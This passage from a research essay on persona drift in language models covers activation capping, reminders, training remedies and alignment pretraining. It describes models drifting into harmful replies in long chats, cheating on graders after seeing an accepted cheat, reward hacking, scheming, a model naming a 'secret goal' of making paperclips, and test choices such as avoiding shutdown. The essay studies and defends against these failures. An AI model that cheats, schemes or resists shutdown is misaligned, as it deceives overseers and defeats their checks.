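|---|---|---|
| Shorter context | Less of the input is unfamiliar | Less evidence for another character |
| Repeated instructions | The model uses them again | They are fresh evidence about the character wanted |
| Training on long conversations of all kinds | Such contexts become familiar | The Assistant becomes a likelier speaker in them |
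| Training on long conversations without slips | Length becomes familiar | Little help once the model has slipped |
| Training to recover from slips in short conversations | Little help with length | The model learns that a slip says little about its character |
| Correcting slips in the history, at the same length | Little help with length | Removes evidence for a careless or hostile character |

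Developers mostly shorten contexts, repeat instructions and train on long conversations of all kinds. Each of these fixes makes sense under both readings, so its success can't show which reading is correct.

### Limiting how far activations can move

Lu and colleagues tried a more direct way to hold a model in the Assistant persona, which they call activation capping. As the model writes, software measures where its activations lie on the Assistant Axis. If they lie too far from the Assistant, the software moves them back to a set limit. Otherwise it leaves them alone. For the activations *h* at one layer, the rule is

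*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the limit. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of *v* to bring the position up to τ. In the earlier example with only two activations, a limit of 5 would turn (3, 9) into (5, 9) and leave (6, 9) as it was.

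Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so the researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the limit, τ, at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of replies, both in and out of character, which was also roughly the Assistant's average position. A limit this close to the Assistant's average must also move many ordinary replies, although Anthropic says capping leaves most behaviour untouched.

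The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to be a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic put the cut at roughly 50% in its summary. Even a 60% cut would leave between 26% and 35% of replies harmful, compared with at most 4.5% when the model received the same questions without a character to play. The researchers picked the layers and the limit by comparing settings on these same tests, which tends to overstate how well the best setting works.

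These prompts are short and test resistance to an assigned character. The evidence on drift over a conversation comes from a handful of replayed case studies. With capping, Qwen responded with suitable caution to the user who believed in its awakening, and Llama responded to signs of serious distress with a suggestion to talk to other people. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so these replays don't show how a real person would have responded to the changed replies.

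The method also needs access to a model's activations, which customers of commercial models don't have. Lu and colleagues used few benchmarks and tested it on open models without reasoning training, so it is unknown how much the method would reduce a current frontier model's performance.

Capping pushes back harder the further the model has moved, so no amount of context can carry the activations past the limit on that axis, whereas enough evidence can outweigh a stronger prior. But capping would also hold back a model that had simply lost the Assistant's habits, so its success doesn't show why the model moved. The right position also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour, as Ding and colleagues found when they steered Qwen back along the axis.

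### Reminders during a conversation

A reminder needs no access to the model's internals. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a steady level and that reminders lower this level. At each turn *t* they compared a model's next-token probabilities, *q*ₜ, with those of GPT-4.1, *p*ₜ, which they used as a stand-in for behaviour consistent with the goal:

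*D*ₜ = KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ).

In one experiment, three open models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's rating of how well the customers kept to the goal by 16% to 27%.

To estimate the steady level, Dongre and colleagues fitted the line

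*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise.

The expected change in divergence is zero when divergence equals −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 70B, *a* was 15.5 and *b* was −1.05, so this level was 14.8. When the slope *b* is negative, a high divergence tends to fall on the next turn, which the researchers interpret as a restoring force.

Pure noise around a constant level would also give a slope of −1, since an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. Three of the six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.05, so the apparent restoring force may be only noise. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders is −2.44. Taken literally, this means that any deviation changes sign and grows by 44% at every turn, so the level would not be stable. Reminders lowered the estimated level for this model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7.

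A model that didn't drift at all could also stay at a steady distance from GPT-4.1 from its first reply to its last. The experiment is better evidence that reminders help than that drift levels off.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a comparison from September 2026, found that persona drift did not level off within 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Without intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most signs of ADHD had disappeared by the end.

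The researchers ran 200 conversations under each of six conditions. In some, the software added a prompt at fixed points, and in others only when the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value. The third column gives the reduction in the rate of decline after the second of the seven ratings.

| Prompt | Timing | Slower decline | First and last average score |
|---|---|---|---|
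| None | | | 27.5, 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder to stay in character | Fixed | 22% | 26.9, 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder to stay in character | After drift | 27% | 26.6, 10.6 |
| Full description of the character | Fixed | 35% | 26.3, 13.2 |
| Full description of the character | After drift | 38% | 26.2, 12.9 |
| New instruction on the behaviours that had changed | After drift | 87% | 26.6, 18.9 |

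Prompting the model only after it drifted worked no better overall than prompting it on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the prompt then always comes late. Repeating the full description worked modestly better than giving the short reminder.

The benefits were brief. When the software repeated the description in a prompt on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a prompt and fell by an average of 5.2 across intervals without one, though the second average includes the steep decline before the first prompt. The software deleted each prompt after a single reply, and the decline resumed, as expected.

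A few sentences about particular behaviours worked much better than repeating the character's full description. If the character had faded only because its description was far back in the context, repeating the description should have worked about as well as anything could. On the inference reading, the student's recent symptom-free replies are evidence against the description, and a targeted correction addresses those replies. But the model that wrote the corrections had the scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. Its corrections could therefore specify which symptoms to show, and this alone might account for much of the advantage.

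### What a reminder changes

A reminder might restore an instruction that the model had stopped using, or it might add evidence about who is speaking. Ding and colleagues ran controls that partly separate these explanations. Their remedy, an "anchor", is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens inserted between the coding session and the test question. One user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences. Another shows it how to answer a request with a bare command. Each is followed by a short scripted reply.

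The controls kept the anchor's structure but replaced its content with unrelated requests. The table gives Claude Sonnet 5's average grades across ten sessions. A grade of 3 means fully like the Assistant.

| Text added to the coding session | Average grade |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchange about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
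| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges raised the grade by 0.36 to 0.62 points, although they restored no instruction about the model's character. They do show an assistant being brief and obedient, which counts as evidence about the model's character under the inference reading. Under the breakdown reading, the grade could have risen because a few lines of ordinary chat made the end of the context familiar again.

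The rest of the anchor's effect depends on its content, which nearly supplies the answers to the test questions. The anchor states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and one question asks what kind of code the model finds most beautiful. The coding session had hardly changed Claude Opus 4.1's low grades, yet the anchor raised that model's average to 2.77, so the anchor can't have worked by undoing the session's influence.

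In a more informative test, Ding and colleagues moved the identity reminder to the system prompt, with up to about 30,000 characters of the session after it. Four Claude models then averaged between 2.50 and 2.85, only slightly below their results with the anchor and far above the 0.83 to 1.67 they scored without a reminder. The instruction still had most of its effect from the start of the context, which counts against the idea that drift in these sessions comes from early instructions losing their effect, at least over that distance.

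The anchor's effect also lasted. Its lead over the exchange about unit conversions was 0.83 points immediately and 0.99 points much later in the session. If every coding message added evidence for a speaker with opinions, that lead should have shrunk. The result fits the model continuing to follow a plain statement better than it fits either a changed prior or a return to familiar text.

The anchor's content made no clear difference to how often Sonnet 5 met strict format requirements. Without a reminder, the rate was 82%, and most failures were correct output wrapped in unwanted formatting. The rate was 90% with the anchor and 89% with the exchange about unit conversions, so any tidy exchange seems to be enough to restore clean formatting.

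### Shortening or correcting the history

Starting a new chat is the simplest remedy, but it is the least informative about causes because it removes the length and the content together, as Microsoft's cap on Bing chats did. Compaction shortens the context but keeps a summary of the content, and it made almost no difference to drift in the coding sessions. This is some evidence against an explanation based on length, although the shift was already present in very short stretches of those sessions.

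Correcting mistakes in the history distinguishes the two readings because it leaves the length unchanged. Sinha and colleagues' largest models did better with error-free histories, which favours the inference reading. For agents, correcting the history is riskier than adding a note with the correct value, because it can hide an error that still needs fixing, as happened with Pakhomov and colleagues' agents.

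### Training for long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. This comes close to stating the breakdown reading outright. However, the statement reports no test that separates the effect of the number of messages from the effect of their content, and a user who has talked about suicide for hours has also supplied a lot of content.

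OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models resist self-conditioning, which gives some reason to expect this to help. By October, OpenAI had also post-trained GPT-5 further with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and had built a test from long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations, and that the updated GPT-5 stayed more reliable over the length of a conversation than its predecessor.

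The next change, in May 2026, went against the idea of protecting a model from its history. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs within a conversation and introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. A summary restores some of the content that a new chat would have removed. OpenAI wants the model to infer more about the user from the past, which is compatible with the model inferring less about its own character.

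Long agent tasks are harder to prepare for. OpenAI reported in 2026 that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests missed. The company paused access, made new tests from the behavior it had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access under monitoring. If unfamiliar situations cause drift, it is harder to train away in these tasks because developers may not know which situations to include until the model has reached them.

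One way to find such situations is to let the model generate them during training. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with models that play human characters, in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. The model wrote its part in whole dialogues, so it practised in contexts that its own replies had helped to create. A judge model gave each reply a reward between 0 and 1 for consistency, and the training algorithm treated each reply as one action based on the entire dialogue so far. The method cut inconsistency by over 55%, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, and Abdulhai and colleagues found it more effective than training on example dialogues or prompting alone.

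The overall result fits both readings, since the training makes the model's own dialogues familiar and also rewards it for keeping the right character. The choice of reward matters more. One measure compares a reply with the description of the character, and another compares it with the model's own earlier lines. Suppose a model playing a vegetarian says at turn 5 that it enjoyed a steak. Rewarding agreement with the description teaches it to go back to being a vegetarian, while rewarding agreement with its earlier lines teaches it to keep liking steak and to treat its past behaviour as a guide to who it is. On the inference reading, the second reward would make drift worse after any slip.

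An experiment could use this difference to test the readings. Researchers would train one copy of a model on long conversations without slips, and another on short conversations with a planted slip, rewarding recovery. They would then test both copies in long conversations, with and without planted slips. If unfamiliar length causes drift, the copy trained on long conversations should drift less, especially where there are no slips. If the model is inferring its character from its own behaviour, the copy trained to recover should do better after a slip, even though it was never trained on long conversations.

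## Whether broad pretraining protects alignment

Pretraining text contains quarrels, confessions, bug reports and a great deal of fiction, so a model has probably read about most kinds of situation its users will put it in. Some people take this as a reason to expect good behaviour. Their argument rests on two premises:

- Pretraining covers almost every kind of situation that a deployed model will meet.
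- Models behave as intended in the kinds of situation that training covered.

If both claims are true, deployed models should rarely behave in unintended ways, however long they run. If drift is a failure on unfamiliar input, the claim about coverage is wrong, because training left out long sessions. If drift is correct inference from context, coverage may be as wide as the optimists think, but it includes liars and careless workers, and a model that has learned to predict them won't necessarily behave as its developers intend.

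### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone defends the argument in such a simple form, but Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope come closest. They run a website called AI Optimists and, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Their *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) responds to an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can pursue its own. Joe Carlsmith, who researches AI risk, had argued that a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest model needs fairly specific goals, so training would be more likely to produce a schemer, other things equal.

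Belrose and Pope replied that the same counting argument would show that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Of the rules that fit those 992 sums, vastly more fail on other sums than succeed, yet the network generalised. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that fit their training examples but fail on new ones, by rewarding a classifier for doing badly on new examples. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training found a nearby network that scored 98.5%.

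Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a manageable problem to train systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". But training can only select for good behaviour in the scenarios it contains, so their conclusion is reassuring about deployment only if those scenarios resemble the ones models meet in use, or if good behaviour carries over from one to the other. They also concede that training data may show contradictory patterns of behaviour. They call it an open question which patterns prevail in unfamiliar situations and how the patterns affect agents over long periods. Drift raises both questions, so Belrose and Pope should not be read as ruling it out.

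Pope's earlier essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), argues that developers' success in teaching a tendency "roughly follows the amount of available data" showing it. There are many records of people acting on ordinary human values, so those values should be comparatively easy to teach. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) gives pretraining an even larger role. It argues that post-training selects from values already supplied by pretraining, and that the resulting disposition "even travels with the model when it is transformed into an agent".

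Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), defends a more cautious version. He thinks aligned behaviour has generalised fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar inputs, and that an AI only has to be safe on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He also complains that people treat Bing's chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard without treating the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it is easy. That is a fair point about ordinary chatbots, but Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on aligned behaviour generalising in AIs that are smarter than people and have alien motives.

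### How far coverage reaches

Nearly every long context is new as a string, so coverage can't require that a model has read the same text before. The addition example shows that it needn't require anything close to that, since the 992 training problems were about 0.001% of the possible pairs. However, the remaining problems were of the same kind as the training problems, while pretraining may contain very little text like a 300-turn coding session.

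Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test looks fairly different from the training data. This supports the optimists, but test performance can be predictable and still be lower than training performance. If every model scores 20 points lower on unfamiliar input, their ranking stays the same even though they all do worse.

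The evidence on length is also mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that smaller models lost accuracy over error-free histories, which counts against coverage. The largest models they tested lost hardly any, so this kind of gap seems to shrink as models improve.

The greater difficulty is that pretraining may cover situations that post-training does not, such as long quarrels. Broad pretraining therefore protects alignment only if the Assistant's good behaviour carries over from the situations in post-training to the much wider range in pretraining.

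Pessimists often compare this problem to human evolution. Our ancestors evolved to like honey and meat, and their descendants developed a taste for ice cream. Pope replies that evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how people learn, and each modern person then learned to like ice cream by eating it. The example therefore compares two learners trained in different environments, and Pope expects them to differ from each other more than a single trained system would change when given new input.

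A language model's weights stay fixed during a long conversation, which resembles Pope's safer case, but the model still learns from its context. In Vaid's experiments, seeing one accepted cheat made GPT-5.6 Luna cheat almost every time, without any retraining. Fixed weights therefore guarantee less stability than Pope's distinction suggests.

### What a better predictor learns about bad characters

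Pretraining teaches a model to predict bad behaviour as well as good, so a model trained on fiction about AI learns how fictional AIs misbehave. For example, in *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening words of its private reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that sacrifices everything to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

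Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this particular goal. Pretraining is the more likely source. The context was a few lines long and the story was familiar, so neither length nor unfamiliar input explains the answer. The researchers had already introduced a secret goal in their opening words and left the model to name it, so the test doesn't show that Claude had one.

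A better predictor needs less evidence to recognise such a character. In the earlier example, one error raised the probability of the careless character from 5% to 51% because the model had learned that careless people err 20 times as often as careful ones. A weaker predictor that estimated they err only five times as often would have moved to 21%, so a single slip would have misled it less.

The same skill also lets a model recognise a careful character sooner, or notice that an error came from a misleading question. Better prediction is therefore dangerous mainly when the context looks like the record of someone careless or malicious, whether or not that impression is accurate.

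Narrow evidence can have broad effects during training too. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests went on to say, in unrelated conversations, that they wished to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader misalignment did not appear. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code is evidence that the writer is malicious only if the user wanted good code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, so unfamiliar code can't account for the difference.

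The researcher Owain Evans draws a related conclusion in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises. A model can combine training examples that each look harmless with what it knows from pretraining, and infer a much broader character. Filtering out obviously harmful examples one at a time would not prevent this. More knowledge from pretraining gives the model more ways to connect the examples.

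### Why the Assistant may have an advantage

An optimist can grant that pretraining teaches bad characters but reply that it also teaches many helpful ones, which post-training can build on. Lu and colleagues found evidence for this in base models, the versions before post-training. They took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then steered the corresponding base models along it. Base models don't follow instructions, so Lu and colleagues gave them openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength.

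When the researchers steered towards the Assistant, more of the continuations described supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants, and fewer described a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful, harmless human types that the base model already represents, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

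This is good evidence that post-training doesn't have to create the Assistant from nothing, but weaker evidence that the Assistant will last. The researchers supplied the push towards helpful people, and a base model without that push may continue as anyone. The other end of the axis seems to come from pretraining as well. When Lu and colleagues had Gemma's base model read replies the post-trained version had written in character, the main differences between characters were nearly identical in the two versions, so the base model had already learned about both consultants and ghosts.

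Another reply is that ordinary conversations contain little evidence that the model should play a bad character. In Lu and colleagues' coding and writing conversations, all three models stayed within the Assistant's usual range, which supports this reply. A clever user could easily make ChatGPT break its rules in 2023, but Pope similarly observed that the vast majority of ordinary conversations stayed on course and that the model did not steer them towards inputs that would break its own safeguards.

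The therapy-like and philosophical conversations are harder to reconcile with Pope's view. Nobody was attacking the model in them, but its warm replies encouraged the personal messages that made it drift. A model may therefore help create the context that changes it, even if no part of it aims to.

### How much a strong prior protects

The log-odds formula implies that enough contrary evidence can overcome even a strong prior for the Assistant. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether post-training does more than strengthen this prior. They considered two ways it could suppress an unwanted behaviour, either by making the behaviour improbable at the start or by damaging the model's knowledge of how to produce it.

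Their formula separates these effects. Let ρ⁺ be the prior probability of the unwanted behaviour and ρ⁻ the prior probability of the alternative. Let P⁺ be the probability of a typical unwanted answer if the unwanted behaviour is in force, and P⁻ its probability if the alternative is. After *n* examples of the unwanted behaviour,

log odds = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + *K* · *n* · log(P⁺/P⁻),

where *K* measures how much the model learns from each example. If *w* is the resulting probability of the unwanted behaviour, the model gives the next unwanted answer a probability of *w*P⁺ + (1 − *w*)P⁻.

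As *n* grows, *w* approaches 1 and the prior stops mattering. If P⁺ is 0.8, the model eventually gives the next unwanted answer a probability of 0.8, however small ρ⁺ was. Post-training that only lowers ρ⁺ delays the behaviour. To prevent it from returning at full strength, post-training would have to lower P⁺ or stop the model from learning from the examples.

Arora and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text from five hidden sources, a design introduced by Xie and colleagues, and then fine-tuned each network on text from only one source. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning strongly shifted the network's prior towards that source but left its knowledge of the other four largely intact, so examples in the context could still lead it to predict text from them. More fine-tuning damaged that knowledge too. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before examples in the context stopped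 having this effect.

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, filling the context with examples of harmful answers or of undesirable personality traits. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of these behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated probability still approached 1. They conclude that post-training had not reduced how well the model could learn harmful behaviour from context.

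That conclusion depends on a formula that fits the data about as well as three alternatives. Across seven post-trained models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for the others, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian. The formula did better at forecasting. When they fitted it to the first 5% of the examples given to the small networks, it predicted the remaining 95% with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. Bigelow and colleagues had not tested this kind of forecast. However, a small network processing artificial text is very different from a chatbot at turn 100.

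The real models also provided some evidence for the breakdown reading. Many of them got worse near the end of their context windows, so Arora and colleagues used only the first 90% of each window. Their results therefore cover learning from context only where the models still worked properly.

The two formulas also differ in how much a stronger prior raises the threshold. Bigelow and colleagues' formula discounts later examples, and in the earlier illustration, lowering *b*, the starting log odds of the rival persona, from −6 to −12 raised the threshold from 16 examples to 64. Arora and colleagues' formula doesn't discount later examples, so if each example adds 0.375 to the log odds, the same change raises the threshold from 16 to only 32. The table uses the formula with the discount, which is more favorable to the view that broad pretraining protects alignment.

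| Examples of the rival persona | Its probability if *b* = −6 | Its probability if *b* = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 50% | 0.25% |
| 36 | 95% | 5% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 95% |

The stronger prior makes the difference between an even chance and a very small one at 16 examples, but it hardly matters at 100. How well the prior protects a model therefore depends on how much evidence its conversations contain.

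The examples in the table all strongly favour the rival, as they would in a deliberate attack. If each message in an ordinary conversation has a tenth of the effect, the threshold rises to 1,600 messages at *b* = −6 and 6,400 at *b* = −12. Few chats last that long, and if some messages favour the Assistant, the rival may never take over. This is probably the strongest reason for optimism about everyday use. It is less reassuring for agents, since the longest coding session in Ding and colleagues' collection had 2,484 user turns.

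### Models trained heavily with rewards

Arora and colleagues suggest that post-training may have changed only the prior because developers used so little computing power on it compared with pretraining. If so, the result may not hold for current agents, which receive much more training with rewards. The small networks give some reason to expect a difference, because enough fine-tuning did damage what they had learned about the other sources. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, changed what the networks had learned about every source, including the one it was meant to favour. Heavy post-training might therefore remove an unwanted behaviour that lighter training only delays, but it might also damage wanted behaviour.

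*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* illustrates this possibility with a market in which many traders bet on the next token, and the richest have the most influence on the model's prediction. Pretraining makes the traders behind many different characters rich. Post-training then transfers their money to the traders behind the Assistant, which could explain why post-trained models often become worse at creative writing. If the other traders have almost nothing left, a context would need an enormous amount of evidence to restore their influence.

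Recent models behave as though some alternatives remain. Several models in Menon and colleagues' study continued another agent's drift, and GPT-5.6 Luna readily took up cheating. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the same experiments, and thinking versions of Qwen3 ignored their own past errors. These results suggest that post-training can greatly reduce how much some contexts influence a model. They don't show whether it does so by lowering the model's prior on the alternatives or by removing its knowledge of them, because nobody has fitted Arora and colleagues' formula to the same model before and after heavy training with rewards.

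Training with rewards can also teach a model to cheat, a problem that has little to do with characters in books. Belrose and Pope argue that virtually all AIs, including those trained with rewards, learn to imitate some distribution of data. With rewards, much of that data consists of the model's own successful attempts. If a faulty grader accepts cheating, those attempts will include cheats, and the model will be trained thoroughly on cheating. It may then cheat in a familiar situation, with no drift and nothing unusual in its context.

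Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact behaviour they don't know. Evans thinks most sophisticated agency in current models works through personas, but that reward hacking may show a drive to score well that has not become part of the Assistant persona. If so, neither broad pretraining nor a strong prior on the Assistant would be enough to control that drive.

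### Changing what pretraining says about AI

Developers could also change the characters that a model learns about in pretraining. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of admirable AIs to the training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of whether such text matters. They define a base model's alignment prior as the range of good and bad behaviour it draws on when acting as a given persona. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed in its content about AI.

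The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. They left the data unaltered for one model. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. For the last two, they added about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, to the original data. Both sets of documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices, but the AIs behaved badly in one set and well in the other.

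The test had 4,174 questions. Each put the model in the role of an AI assistant in some situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action would help an AI with almost any bad goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. The artificial documents covered the same scenarios as 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no artificial documents were based on them. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

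| Training data | Questions whose scenarios the documents covered | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on data filtered to remove discussion of AI behaved better than the model trained on the original data. This counts against the claim that broad coverage protects alignment, because the natural coverage did harm here. But adding good examples helped far more than removing the existing discussion. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, while the filtered data contained almost no AIs in such situations. Coverage seems to help when it includes examples of good behavior in the relevant kind of situation.

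The textbook results are better evidence of generalisation, since a model may do well on the other questions only because it was trained on thousands of documents about the same choice. But both sets of questions used the same two-answer format, and midtraining had included multiple-choice questions.

The effect survived post-training on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training. When a system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the original data. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better after post-training than the model trained on the original data, which doesn't fit the simple account that more stories about bad AIs always make a model more likely to act like one. Tice and colleagues suggest that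 early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

Developers may not have to repeat pretraining to get most of the benefit. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the researchers had added the good examples throughout training and 15.2% when they had added about a tenth as much data at the very end. The average score on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

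On the log-odds scale, the drop from 45% to 9% is a change of about 2. If a change of that size applied to a rival persona's prior, it would raise the earlier threshold of 16 examples to about 30. This estimate is rough, because the share of misaligned answers to short questions isn't the same as a persona's prior. Tice and colleagues did not test long conversations, and they say their models can't handle realistic agent tasks. Their results concern how the Assistant starts out, and we don't know how much contrary text it would take to undo the improvement.

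They also used no reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that current agents receive. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested their documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and question answering, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

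On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On a wider set of chat tests, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of what the AIs in them chose. On agent tests, which included opportunities to cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

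These results don't rule out a larger effect from other documents. The copies read about 340 million tokens of the added documents, less than Tice and colleagues' models did, and only after pretraining had finished. But the results show that a better alignment prior can affect answers to questions close to the added text without measurably changing how the model behaves as an agent. In the chat and agent tests, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents had.
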